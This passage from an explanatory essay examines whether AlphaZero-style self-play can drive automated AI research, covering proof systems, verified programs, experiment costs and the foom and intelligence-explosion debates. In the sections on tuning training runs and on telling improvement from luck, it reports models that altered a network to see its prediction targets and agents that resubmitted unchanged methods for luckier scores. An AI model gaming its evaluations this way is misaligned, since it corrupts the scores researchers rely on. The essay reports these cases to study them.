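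In experiments with Isabelle, another proof language, Dong and Ma took STP at two stages of its training and continued with expert iteration alone. Both times, progress was slower than with the conjecturer. The prover could prove at least 47% of the conjectures, which gave it far more successful attempts to learn from. But when they trained a final model from scratch on the proofs from the Lean run, adding the proofs of conjectures to the training data raised its benchmark scores by only 2 or 3 percentage points. This suggests that the conjectures helped mainly by enabling the model to prove more human-derived statements, whose proofs it could then train on.

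Checking proofs was also slow. In early runs, Lean took twice as long to check the proofs as the model took to write them, so Dong and Ma began to reward proofs that Lean could check quickly.

Later work also uses the checker's feedback on failed proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses STP as its baseline and rewards a model for individual tactics, so a failed proof can still earn reward for its sound steps. OProver, a more recent system, reads Lean's error messages and revises its proofs. A model card reproduced by AlphaNeural lists its score as 93.3% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. STP scored far lower with a hundred times as many attempts, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the feedback alone.

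### Programs with proofs

Software developers usually check a program by running it on examples, but a wrong program may pass. A program meant to return the absolute value of a 32-bit integer may work for 3, 0 and −3 but fail for −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart is too large to store. A formal *specification* states which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output for every one of them. The programmer supplies a proof along with the code, and a verifier accepts them only if the code meets the specification for every allowed input.

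*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of checking for self-play. Its system, PSV, writes specifications and then tries to satisfy them with Rust programs, which a tool called Verus verifies. Every program Verus accepts meets the specification, but it may reject some correct ones. PSV therefore trains its solver only on accepted programs and does not penalize it for rejected ones.

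The proposer's weights never change. Its prompt contains 12 earlier specifications and an instruction to write a new one at a given difficulty level. Each earlier specification is labeled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how many of the solver's ten attempts succeeded. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely. The solver succeeded in 55% of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at those meant to be hard.

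The table shows how often a model with 3 billion weights produced a verified program in a single attempt. All the trained versions started from the specifications in Dafny2Verus, a set of 274 problems, so the first column measures success on problems used in training, though the training included no human-written solutions. The other two benchmarks were not used in training.

| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
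|---|---|---|---|
| None (an earlier method that uses only prompting) | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Verified solutions to the starting problems | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| PSV | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| PSV without difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| PSV with the same examples in every prompt | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |
| PSV without checking solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the solver trained on all of its attempts, right or wrong. The extra problems barely helped, and the model did about as well as one trained only on verified solutions to the starting problems, or slightly worse. R-Zero had improved with a much less reliable answer key, but its majority vote removed many of the wrong answers. Changing the examples in the prompt helped more than labeling their difficulty, probably because it gave the solver about two and a half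 times as many different questions.

Raising the number of new questions per round from 4,000 to 32,000 also increased PSV's Dafny2Verus score from 59.5% to 74.3%, or about 5 points per doubling. PSV did much better when it adapted its questions to the solver's progress than when it wrote the same number in advance. With 1,000 questions in total, it scored 21.0% if it wrote them all at once and 42.3% if it wrote them over five rounds, updating the solver and the prompts in between.

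Verus does not check whether a specification is any good. For example, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy a specification that requires only that the output be a sorted list. PSV checks that each specification is well formed, and fewer than half of the distinct ones were, but a well-formed specification can still require something useless. For the benchmarks, people had already decided what each program should do.

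### Searching for faster algorithms

Some problems have an exact test of correctness and also a measure of quality, such as the number of steps a program takes. Multiplying two complex numbers, $(a + bi)(c + di)$, seems to need four multiplications: $ac$, $bd$, $ad$ and $bc$. But three are enough, because

$$ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) - ac - bd$$

Anyone can confirm this shortcut by expanding the brackets, but finding it takes some ingenuity. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar one for multiplying two-by-two matrices, or tables of numbers, using seven multiplications instead of eight.

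DeepMind turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. In AlphaTensor (2022), which adapted AlphaZero, each move adds one multiplication, and the player wins when the multiplications combine to give exactly the right product. Shorter games score higher. AlphaDev (2023) applied the same idea to short sorting programs, which were built one machine instruction at a time and scored for correctness and speed. Neither system needed an opponent to set the difficulty, because a better algorithm always scored higher than the last one.

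AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is more general. People supply a program and code that scores it. Gemini models propose changes, the scoring code tests them, and the best versions go into the prompts for further changes. AlphaEvolve searches for better programs without changing the language models' weights, so it does not itself train a model. However, Google DeepMind reported that it sped up software used to train Gemini and reduced training time slightly, helping in a small way to develop the models' successors.

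Speed is a less exact score than a proof, because measured times vary from run to run and apply only to the hardware and inputs tested. Correctness may also rest on tests instead of proof, so a search for fast programs can select one that is fast because it skips an untested case. In all three systems, people decided which calculation was worth speeding up.

### Which problems are worth posing

A system with a proof checker still has to find theorems to prove. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) examines when a prover and a conjecturer can keep making progress. It models all theorems as a network in which two theorems are linked if any prover would have nearly the same chance of proving each. The conjecturer moves from known theorems to linked ones, and the prover trains on those.

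Chen and Li prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If each round added 10%, 50 rounds would multiply the total by more than 100. The main assumption is that, for any finite collection of theorems, at least a fixed fraction of its links lead to theorems outside it. Nobody has shown that these assumptions hold for real mathematics and real provers.

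Even if it did, the new theorems could all be harder and harder exercises in arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems that lie close to what the prover knows:

$$|K_\tau(f)| = \#\{x' : \text{some theorem that } f \text{ can prove is within } \tau \text{ links of } x'\}$$

Here $f$ is the prover and $\tau$ is a chosen number of links. Suppose two provers each know six theorems, but the first prover's are all from one area and the second's are from two. The second can reach more new theorems in one step, so it scores higher. Chen and Li design a conjecturer that favors this kind of variety.

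Existing systems have trouble with variety. Chen and Li report that in Minimo, an earlier system that learned mathematics from scratch, the conjectures became longer and more complicated without becoming deeper. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even when its starting theorems are diverse, despite rules meant to prevent this. One of Dong and Ma's examples of STP's work is the conjecture that dividing $x^n - 1$ by $x - 1$ leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the statement is true and a correct proof earns the full reward, even though no mathematician would want the result.

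Exact checking removed the false rewards that made R-Zero's answer key less accurate over time, at least for proofs and verified programs. But it cannot distinguish the remainder conjecture from a theorem that opens up a new field, because both pass the check. Greater variety would reduce repetition, but a prover could still learn a little about many dull subjects. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports the most encouraging result of this kind, in which a system wrote and proved conjectures until it rediscovered a research-level theorem. The paper acknowledges that the statements it highlights were fairly natural to conjecture, and leaves deeper conjectures to future work. For now, STP relies on a collection of human problems to guide its conjectures, and it is hard to say what it would conjecture without one.

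## Which features of board games does AI research share?

A computer can measure success at some AI research tasks, as it can in formal mathematics, while other tasks depend on judgment. A researcher may try to make existing code run faster, tune a training run to produce a better model, design a new learning algorithm, or decide what to study next. If an AI system learned research the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go, each attempt at one of these tasks would be an episode.

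Six features of Go made self-play effective, including low noise, which means that a few hundred games were enough to show which of two players was stronger. The four research tasks share these features to very different degrees:

| | Go | Speeding up code | Tuning a training run | Designing a learning algorithm | Choosing what to study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact consequences | Yes | Yes, on the hardware tested | Only at the scale tested | Only for the tasks and scale tested | No |
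| Free resets | Yes | Yes | Yes, but reruns cost computing | Yes, but reruns cost computing | Rarely |
| Clear score | Win or loss | Running time, if the output is correct | Benchmarks, which may miss the real aim | Skill of the agents it trains | No agreed score |
| Low noise | Yes, after a few hundred games | Mostly | Only after repeated runs | Only after many runs | No, experts disagree |
| Cheap episodes | About a minute | Often minutes | Minutes to months | Many training runs | Months or years |
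| Matched difficulty | From a copy of the player | Any gain raises the score | Gains become rarer | Depends on the practice tasks | No |

### Speeding up code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company gives to each new version of its model Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

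Making code faster resembles Go more closely than the other tasks do, and it is easier in one respect because Claude can run the real program instead of a simulation. Self-driving researchers had to build a simulator and then worry about how it differed from a real road. If a change breaks something, Claude can restore the old file. The task also doesn't need an opponent, since faster code always scores higher, as in AlphaEvolve's searches.

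The 52-fold speedup is a poor measure of how much faster research as a whole becomes. If running code took half of a project's time, making it 52 times as fast would slightly less than double the project's speed. The starting code also had plenty of room for improvement, since a person could quadruple its speed within a day. Code that a company uses for its most expensive training runs probably has much less.

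### Tuning a training run

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could improve the training of other models. In its system, language models propose ideas in plain language and turn each one into code. The system then runs the code on GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) and returns a score.

The system had two tasks. The first was to improve how a small network with 124 million weights learns to predict web text. Each idea got 25 minutes of training on eight GPUs, and a lower prediction error meant a higher score. The second was to improve the reinforcement learning that teaches a 1.5-billion-weight model to solve math problems.

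The search ran for ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round in math and 80 in text prediction. Some prompts were for variations on ideas that had beaten the starting code, and the rest were for completely new ideas. The proportion of variations grew as the search went on.

| Task | Starting code | Best result from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math accuracy after training | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
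| Time to train the text model to a set standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in math came from the best student in a Stanford course that assigned the same task, and the one in text came from a public leaderboard for training this kind of network quickly. The search therefore roughly matched a strong student but was far behind the specialists. That gap may not last. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a later project in which the company Prime Intellect reported that agents beat its human baseline at speeding up this kind of training.

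The score was easier to cheat on than a win at Go. While Si and colleagues were developing the text task, models several times altered the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. In response, the researchers added a final test that makes the network predict one word fragment at a time. They also froze the evaluation settings so the models could not change them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a goal closer to what AI companies need. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small models, including deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their code and results. Each training method was limited to about 30 minutes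 on one GPU.

Their score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. For a benchmark $b$ on which a perfect model scores 1,

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

where the baseline is the model's score before training. A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents had three to five benchmarks for each kind of behavior and tried to maximize the geometric mean of the results. This average multiplies the results together before taking a root, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. The precaution seems to have been worthwhile, because when the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

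For all ten behaviors, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the behaviors. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. But the agents learned from every score, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, so the comparison mostly shows how much it helps to be able to experiment.

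It also covers only problems that somebody already knows how to measure, a limit stated in the paper's title. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that other parts of alignment research are too fuzzy for people to supervise reliably. Researchers could then become confident in a safety method with a serious error that neither they nor their AI systems had noticed. A mistaken safety argument can remain convincing, whereas a Go program's misunderstanding of the game shows up in its losses.

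### From small models to large ones

An experiment on a small model gives a real result about that model. But when researchers use that result to decide how to train a much larger model, they are in effect using the small model as a simulator of the large one, and its predictions may be wrong.

The evidence on how well such results carry over to larger models is mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that the agents' best methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In an earlier Anthropic project, agents studied how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.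 But Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products.

A factor of 4.7 is also small compared with the jumps in scale that a cheap research program would have to make. Si and colleagues used a network with 124 million weights, while one open model from 2024 has 72 billion, about 580 times as many. They acknowledge that they did not test whether their best ideas would work at larger scales or on other data.

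Improvements that work separately may also help less when combined. If two independent changes each cut training time by 20%, together they cut it by 36%. If both fix the same problem, the total cut may still be 20%. Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo with the help of AI tools, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026 that many ways of saving computation probably overlap like this. He also suspects that their benefits are temporary, since some of the tricks that made the Go program KataGo efficient seem to matter less on newer chips. The rules of Go never change, so AlphaGo Zero did not have to relearn what it knew whenever its hardware improved.

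### Telling an improvement from luck

During training, AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only if a new one won more than 55% of 400 games. Silver and colleagues chose this margin "to avoid selecting on noise alone". Two equally strong players would each win 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10 games. The threshold of 220 wins was therefore two standard deviations above an even score, and an equally strong new network would pass by luck only about 2% of the time. The 400 test games also added little computation to the 25,000 games the program played in each round of self-play.

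A training run involves luck too. Its starting weights and the order of its examples are usually random, so the same recipe can produce models with slightly different scores. Suppose these scores typically vary by one point, and a new idea raises the average by half a point. To detect the improvement with the same two-to-one margin, researchers would need about 32 runs with the idea and 32 without it. If each run took 8 GPU-hours (one hour on a machine with eight GPUs), the comparison would take 512 GPU-hours. If each run took 10,000 GPU-hours, the comparison would take 640,000, or more than six hours on 100,000 GPUs.

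The 400-game test in Go required no further training because it compared two finished networks, which can play any number of games. Researchers usually want to compare two ways of training, which means training again. DeepMind faced this problem when it evaluated AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm. Silver and colleagues described two main training runs with networks of different sizes, too few to show how much the outcome varies by chance.

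Trying many ideas makes the problem worse. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores typically varied by one point, the best score would be about 2.6 points too high on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias in their comparison with human researchers, because they selected the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Some of their agents tried to exploit it by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded attempts, with resubmission among the main kinds, and excluded those attempts.

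The usual remedy is to retest the winner on fresh data or with a new training run. That removes the bias from the final score, but the winner may still have beaten a better method by luck.

### What millions of experiments would cost

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. If an AI system needed that many experiments to become an excellent researcher, the time required would depend almost entirely on their size:

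| GPU-hours per experiment | Total for 4.9 million | Time on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (one of the alignment methods) | 2.45 million | 1 day |
| 3.3 (one idea for the text model) | 16 million | 7 days |
| 8 | 39 million | 16 days |
| 10,000 | 49 billion | 56 years |

These figures leave out the computing that the AI researcher would use to think of ideas and write code. They also assume that all the GPUs are always busy, which would be hard to arrange if each round of experiments had to wait for the previous one to finish. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games amount to about 196 rounds of 25,000. If every experiment lasted a week, 196 rounds would take nearly four years, however many GPUs were available.

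But a language model starts with a lot of knowledge about AI research, so it may need far fewer experiments. Si and colleagues ran about 800 ideas in their search on the text task, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents beat the human ideas after about 150 scored methods. Even if each experiment took 10,000 GPU-hours, 100,000 GPUs could run 800 of them in about 80 hours.

That comparison is too favorable in one respect. AlphaGo Zero's games made the player itself stronger, but the 800 experiments only found a better way to train one small network. They did not produce a better researcher, because the weights of the model suggesting ideas never changed. Improving the researcher could take many more than 800 experiments, and these studies don't provide a good estimate of how many.

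### Training a researcher on its own results

In a separate experiment, Si and colleagues did update the model that suggested ideas. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open language model, with the score of each executed idea as its reward. On the text task, the model suggested 128 ideas per round, and testing them all at once took 1,024 GPUs. After 68 rounds, it had suggested about 8,700 ideas.

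The average idea improved on both tasks. On the math task, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, counting ideas that failed to run as zero. But the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. On the text task, the model increasingly repeated two simple suggestions: replacing one standard component of the network with another, and averaging the network's weights over several points in training. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end.

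Complicated ideas were more likely to fail when the system tried to implement them in code, and a failed idea received no reward. The model therefore learned to avoid complicated ideas, and it also wrote less reasoning before each idea it suggested. Yue and colleagues had found a similar pattern in math and coding, where reinforcement learning made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

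Part of the problem comes from rewarding the average result. Suppose one researcher has 100 ideas that each improve a model by 1%, while another has 99 ideas that do nothing and one that improves it by 30%. The averages are 1% and 0.3%, so training on the average would favor the first researcher, although the second has made the more useful discovery. A Go player has less reason to gamble this way, because one win can't make up for 99 losses.

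Rewarding only new records would encourage bolder ideas, but rewards would become rarer over time, whereas a player in self-play wins about half its games however strong it becomes. If a model kept suggesting ideas of the same average quality, its hundredth idea would have a 1% chance of beating all the previous ones and its thousandth a 0.1% chance. The model would have to improve quickly just to keep receiving rewards.

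The experiment is discouraging for the simplest way of applying AlphaGo Zero's approach to research, but it was small. AlphaGo Zero played about 560 games for every one of the experiment's 8,700 ideas. The experiment also had nothing like AlphaGo Zero's tree search, which turned a first guess into a better training target. Si and colleagues briefly tried giving the model earlier results and penalizing similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the first few rounds.

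### Discovering a learning algorithm

DeepMind has had considerable success automating part of the design of learning algorithms, which sounds like more creative work than tuning a training run. Oh et al. (2025) described the system, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. People normally write the rule that a reinforcement learner uses to change its behavior based on experience, such as the formula TD-Gammon used to correct its estimates. DiscoRL replaces that rule with a neural network called the meta-network.

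The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the learners it trains change more or less at random. Many learners train at once, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network. The system estimates how well they perform and calculates how a small change in each of the meta-network's weights would have affected that performance. It adjusts the weights accordingly, and the learners continue with a slightly better rule. After many repetitions, researchers can freeze the rule and use it to train new learners.

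Each learner also makes some predictions with no predefined meaning. The meta-network determines what these predictions should be, so it can discover quantities that human designers had not thought to track. Some turned out to predict large rewards or how uncertain the learner's future choices would be.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues then tested it on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30, without adjusting it. For the second version, Disco103, they added those collections to the training set and tested the result on three further games. They reported that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, and that the rules improved as the number and variety of training games increased. The rules also worked for learners with much larger networks and much more data than those used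 during discovery, so in this case the results of small experiments carried over to a larger scale.

DiscoRL's success is more general than AlphaZero's, because a learning rule it found in one set of games can train players for another, while AlphaZero's chess network could not play shogi. DiscoRL is also some of the best evidence that a machine can do a part of AI research that once required trial and error by experts.

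DiscoRL had most of Go's advantages because it trained on video games. The games supplied a score, and the researchers made every part of the system repeatable, so they could save a run at any point and restart it exactly. DiscoRL also received feedback much more detailed than a score, showing how to change each weight of the meta-network. A system can calculate such feedback only for a design made of numbers that it can adjust gradually, not for a decision such as whether to study learning rules at all. People made that decision for DiscoRL and also chose the games.

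### Choosing what to study

Jang, who mostly used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for his work on Go, said that a job which once required a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing. He found that the models could carry out almost any experiment he described, plot the results and suggest explanations. They were also good at improving a fixed performance measure, and could rewrite code to do so instead of only adjusting settings.

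The models were much worse at choosing the next experiment. According to Jang, they did not step back from an unpromising line of work and ask what the real obstacle was. He often had to ask the question that revealed a fault in the underlying software before Claude could investigate it. He thought that stronger models might solve these problems.

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more systematically. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table differs from a model's training data. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time for each question. The original authors then reviewed the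 agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and abandoned them too soon. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had tried would work.

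More time or computing power would probably not have helped much. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and they rarely used the option to start again with a fresh copy that had no record of the failed attempts. In research of this kind, an agent has to recognize that it should go back, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search returned to earlier positions automatically.

A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex software, attempted the data question and failed in similar ways. It used up its model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best one thoroughly.

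Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model and planned to repeat the work with newer models. These are good reasons not to treat the result as a lasting limit. But bias alone can't easily explain the low scores, because the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

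Those AI reviewers would need to recognize good research reliably before developers could use their verdicts as the missing score and train agents on them through reinforcement learning. Their results don't show that they can, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Human peer review is not a dependable score either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

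Other evidence suggests that AI models' research judgment is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from work sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, then asked different Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 gave the better suggestion 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had made a poor choice, these scores do not show that Claude has better judgment than they do. The improvement between models is more informative, though a Claude model did the judging.

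People disagree about how much this kind of judgment matters. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so automating that work would speed up progress even if people still chose the direction. In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues identify choosing research directions as the bottleneck that keeps people involved. Both could be right, because a process can speed up even if a bottleneck limits how fast it can go. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving results on a known measure.

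### Practicing research on Go

Jang suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Go could become a training environment for AI researchers. An agent would propose changes to a Go program's learning algorithm, write the code and run the experiments. Games against a strong program such as KataGo would test whether the changes had worked. The research would share many problems with work on language models, including distributed computing and noisy experiments, but the final test would be quick and hard to cheat.

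The agent could also earn rewards for predicting an experiment's results before running it, such as how strong a program would become or how its strength would grow with more computing power. The accuracy of these predictions would be a clear measure of one part of research judgment, since a researcher who can predict which ideas will work wastes less time on ideas that won't.

Jang expects some of these skills to carry over to other fields. He pointed out that DeepMind's researchers had spent years on games before working on language models, which had presumably helped them. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, was less sure, because people had blamed Google's slow start in language models on its attachment to older methods.

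Patel also doubted that winning games could identify the most important research. Scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing, changed how companies train language models. But he said it is hard to imagine an automatic test that, in 2015, would have distinguished the scaling laws paper from one with just another plot. Jang agreed that long projects are hard to reward. Deep learning took decades to succeed, and for much of that time a committee judging each step would have called it a bad idea.

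## Does the AlphaZero precedent show that automated AI research can escape data limits?

AlphaGo Zero was announced in October 2017, and within days it became part of an argument about how quickly one AI system could pull ahead of everyone else, and whether it would first need the knowledge that people had accumulated. The same argument has returned with language models, which now do some of the work of AI research but still learn largely from material that people supply.

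### The 2017 exchange

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI could improve fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to need extensive knowledge of each field, and specialized parts that many companies would build and sell to one another. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. It played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, its design was simple, and one laboratory had built it. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI needing to improve its own design.

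Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He expected Hanson's side to fall back on the claim that the real world is full of facts that people have gathered over centuries and that are hard to learn however fast an AI thinks. He wanted people to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it. Skeptics now make a similar argument about data.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like the sorting methods and statistical techniques that already outperform people at particular tasks. He thought AI with abilities as broad as the world economy would need complicated combinations of such tools, so discovering one more was weak evidence either way. He had made a similar argument in *How Different AGI Software*, written after an earlier exchange about Go, which said that innovation comes mostly in many small gains, and more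 from detailed practice than from targeted research.

Language models have since supported part of Yudkowsky's case and undermined another part. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast AI 2027, commented under Yudkowsky's essay some years later that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard network with a lot of computing power beat many specialized programs. That counts against Hanson's view that broad ability requires complicated software. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which discarded human knowledge, GPT-3 learned from a huge amount of human writing, so a general method can make specialized software unnecessary and still need human data.

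The speed of AlphaGo Zero's progress is also less impressive than it first appeared. MIRI (2017), the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, reported in its newsletter that the program had become superhuman within three days using four TPUs. Four TPUs were enough to run the finished program, but training it took far more computing. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also attributed the fast progress to how little people had invested in Go before. If he is right, a similar jump is less likely in AI research, where companies already spend enormous sums.

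*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017), which is about how to make AI systems do what people intend, describes AlphaGo Zero as an example of a more general method. A network makes a quick guess, a slower process runs the network many times to produce a better answer, and training teaches the network to give the better answer immediately. In Go, the slower process is tree search. In other subjects, it might split a question into parts and answer each one, or reason for longer. If this worked for research, a system could, without help from human experts, produce training data better than its own first attempts.

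When Christiano reposted the essay in 2019, a reader pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, and the result keeps the network's judgments tied to actual outcomes. Christiano agreed that this made AlphaGo Zero better grounded than his general method. To use the method for research, an AI company would need both a slower process that reliably improves on first guesses and an equivalent of a game's final result.

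### From human data to none

Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, has claimed that AlphaZero fits a wider pattern in which researchers first get a system to work by training it on human data, then build one that generates its own data and does better. In Minecraft, agents first learned from recordings of human players, and then DreamerV3 obtained diamonds without any recordings. In theorem proving, AlphaProof followed systems trained on human proofs. In this view, developers use human data only until they know how to start the learning without it, and language models should be the next systems to stop relying on it.

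Go fits this pattern well, but the other examples fit less well. DreamerV3 had no demonstrations, but it received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, so its designers had specified the main steps. AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and about a million human problems. The list also omits systems that performed badly without human data. AlphaStar without human games was worse than StarCraft's easiest built-in opponent, and DORA, which learned Diplomacy only by playing copies of itself, did poorly in games with people. Self-generated data has overtaken human data mainly where a program could run the environment and score the result exactly. Language-model systems without an exact check have tended to stop improving after a few rounds.

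David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton made a broader case in 2025 for AI that learns mainly from its own experience instead of from human data. They used "experience" to mean acting in an environment, including the real world, and learning from what happens. Their argument doesn't imply that an AI could learn everything inside a data center, so someone could accept it and still expect an AI to gain the necessary experience slowly.

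### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, has made a more detailed case that a lack of data will not prevent very rapid progress. In his September 2026 essay, he distinguishes three things that AI developers may lack:

- **Quantity** is more data of a kind they already have, such as further coding exercises of the same difficulty.
- **Quality** is data that teaches the same skills at a higher level, such as harder exercises or an expert's step-by-step solutions.
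- **Coverage** is data about skills missing from the existing collection. A company may have thousands of finished financial models, for example, but no record of how anyone builds one.

Davidson then considers three phases of progress. In the first, companies keep enlarging their systems until AI matches people at AI research. He thinks a lack of data could significantly delay this, because training on one task still improves performance on others only to a limited extent, and there is far less data about research judgment than about coding. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job.

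The second phase is a *software intelligence explosion*, a hypothesized period in which AI systems speed up AI progress by improving software, with little growth in computing hardware. Davidson places its start roughly at the point where a company's AIs alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. He guesses that the AIs and researchers together might then make 10 times as much progress as the researchers alone, because they have different strengths.

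He does not expect the quantity of data to matter much in this phase. Progress in software means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Coverage is a more serious difficulty. Today's models understand the Transformer, the network design behind them, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. If an AI invents something equally important, nobody will have written those articles. The next model may then be worse at using the new technique than the old one until the company generates a large and varied set of examples. Davidson calls this cost a "paradigm tax". (AlphaZero avoided anything similar, since each new idea it adopted automatically appeared in its next practice games.)

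Data quality also becomes harder to improve, because companies cannot rely on paid experts and existing software for data better than the best human work. AI would have to produce better examples by thinking for longer, which is Christiano's method, and set itself harder tasks. Davidson thinks this is possible because posing a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

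### Slower, but still accelerating?

Davidson's main reply to these difficulties is that they would lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose the first big improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the next two take 6 and 3 months. If the loss of human data makes every step 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Progress is slower, but it still accelerates. In general, the time for step $n$ is

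$$T_n = h\,T_0\,q^n$$

where $T_0$ is the original length of the first step, $q$ is the ratio of each step to the one before, and $h$ is the slowdown. As long as $h$ stays the same, it has no effect on whether the steps get shorter.

But suppose that the slowdown itself grows by a factor $g$ at each step. Then

$$T_n = h\,T_0\,(qg)^n$$

and the steps get shorter only if $qg$ is less than 1. In the example, where $q$ is one half, a slowdown that doubled each time would make every step take 18 months. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. R-Zero shows that it need not, because its answer key became less accurate with every round as the questions became harder. A proof checker, by contrast, is just as reliable for a hard theorem as for an easy one. It is unclear which of these AI research would resemble, and different kinds of research may well behave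 differently.

Davidson says he would be surprised if data limits made the explosion take more than twice as long. He has not measured this, but he reasons that data in many areas has already been approaching the level of the best human work, and that if progress in those areas has not slowed, data limits may have little effect.

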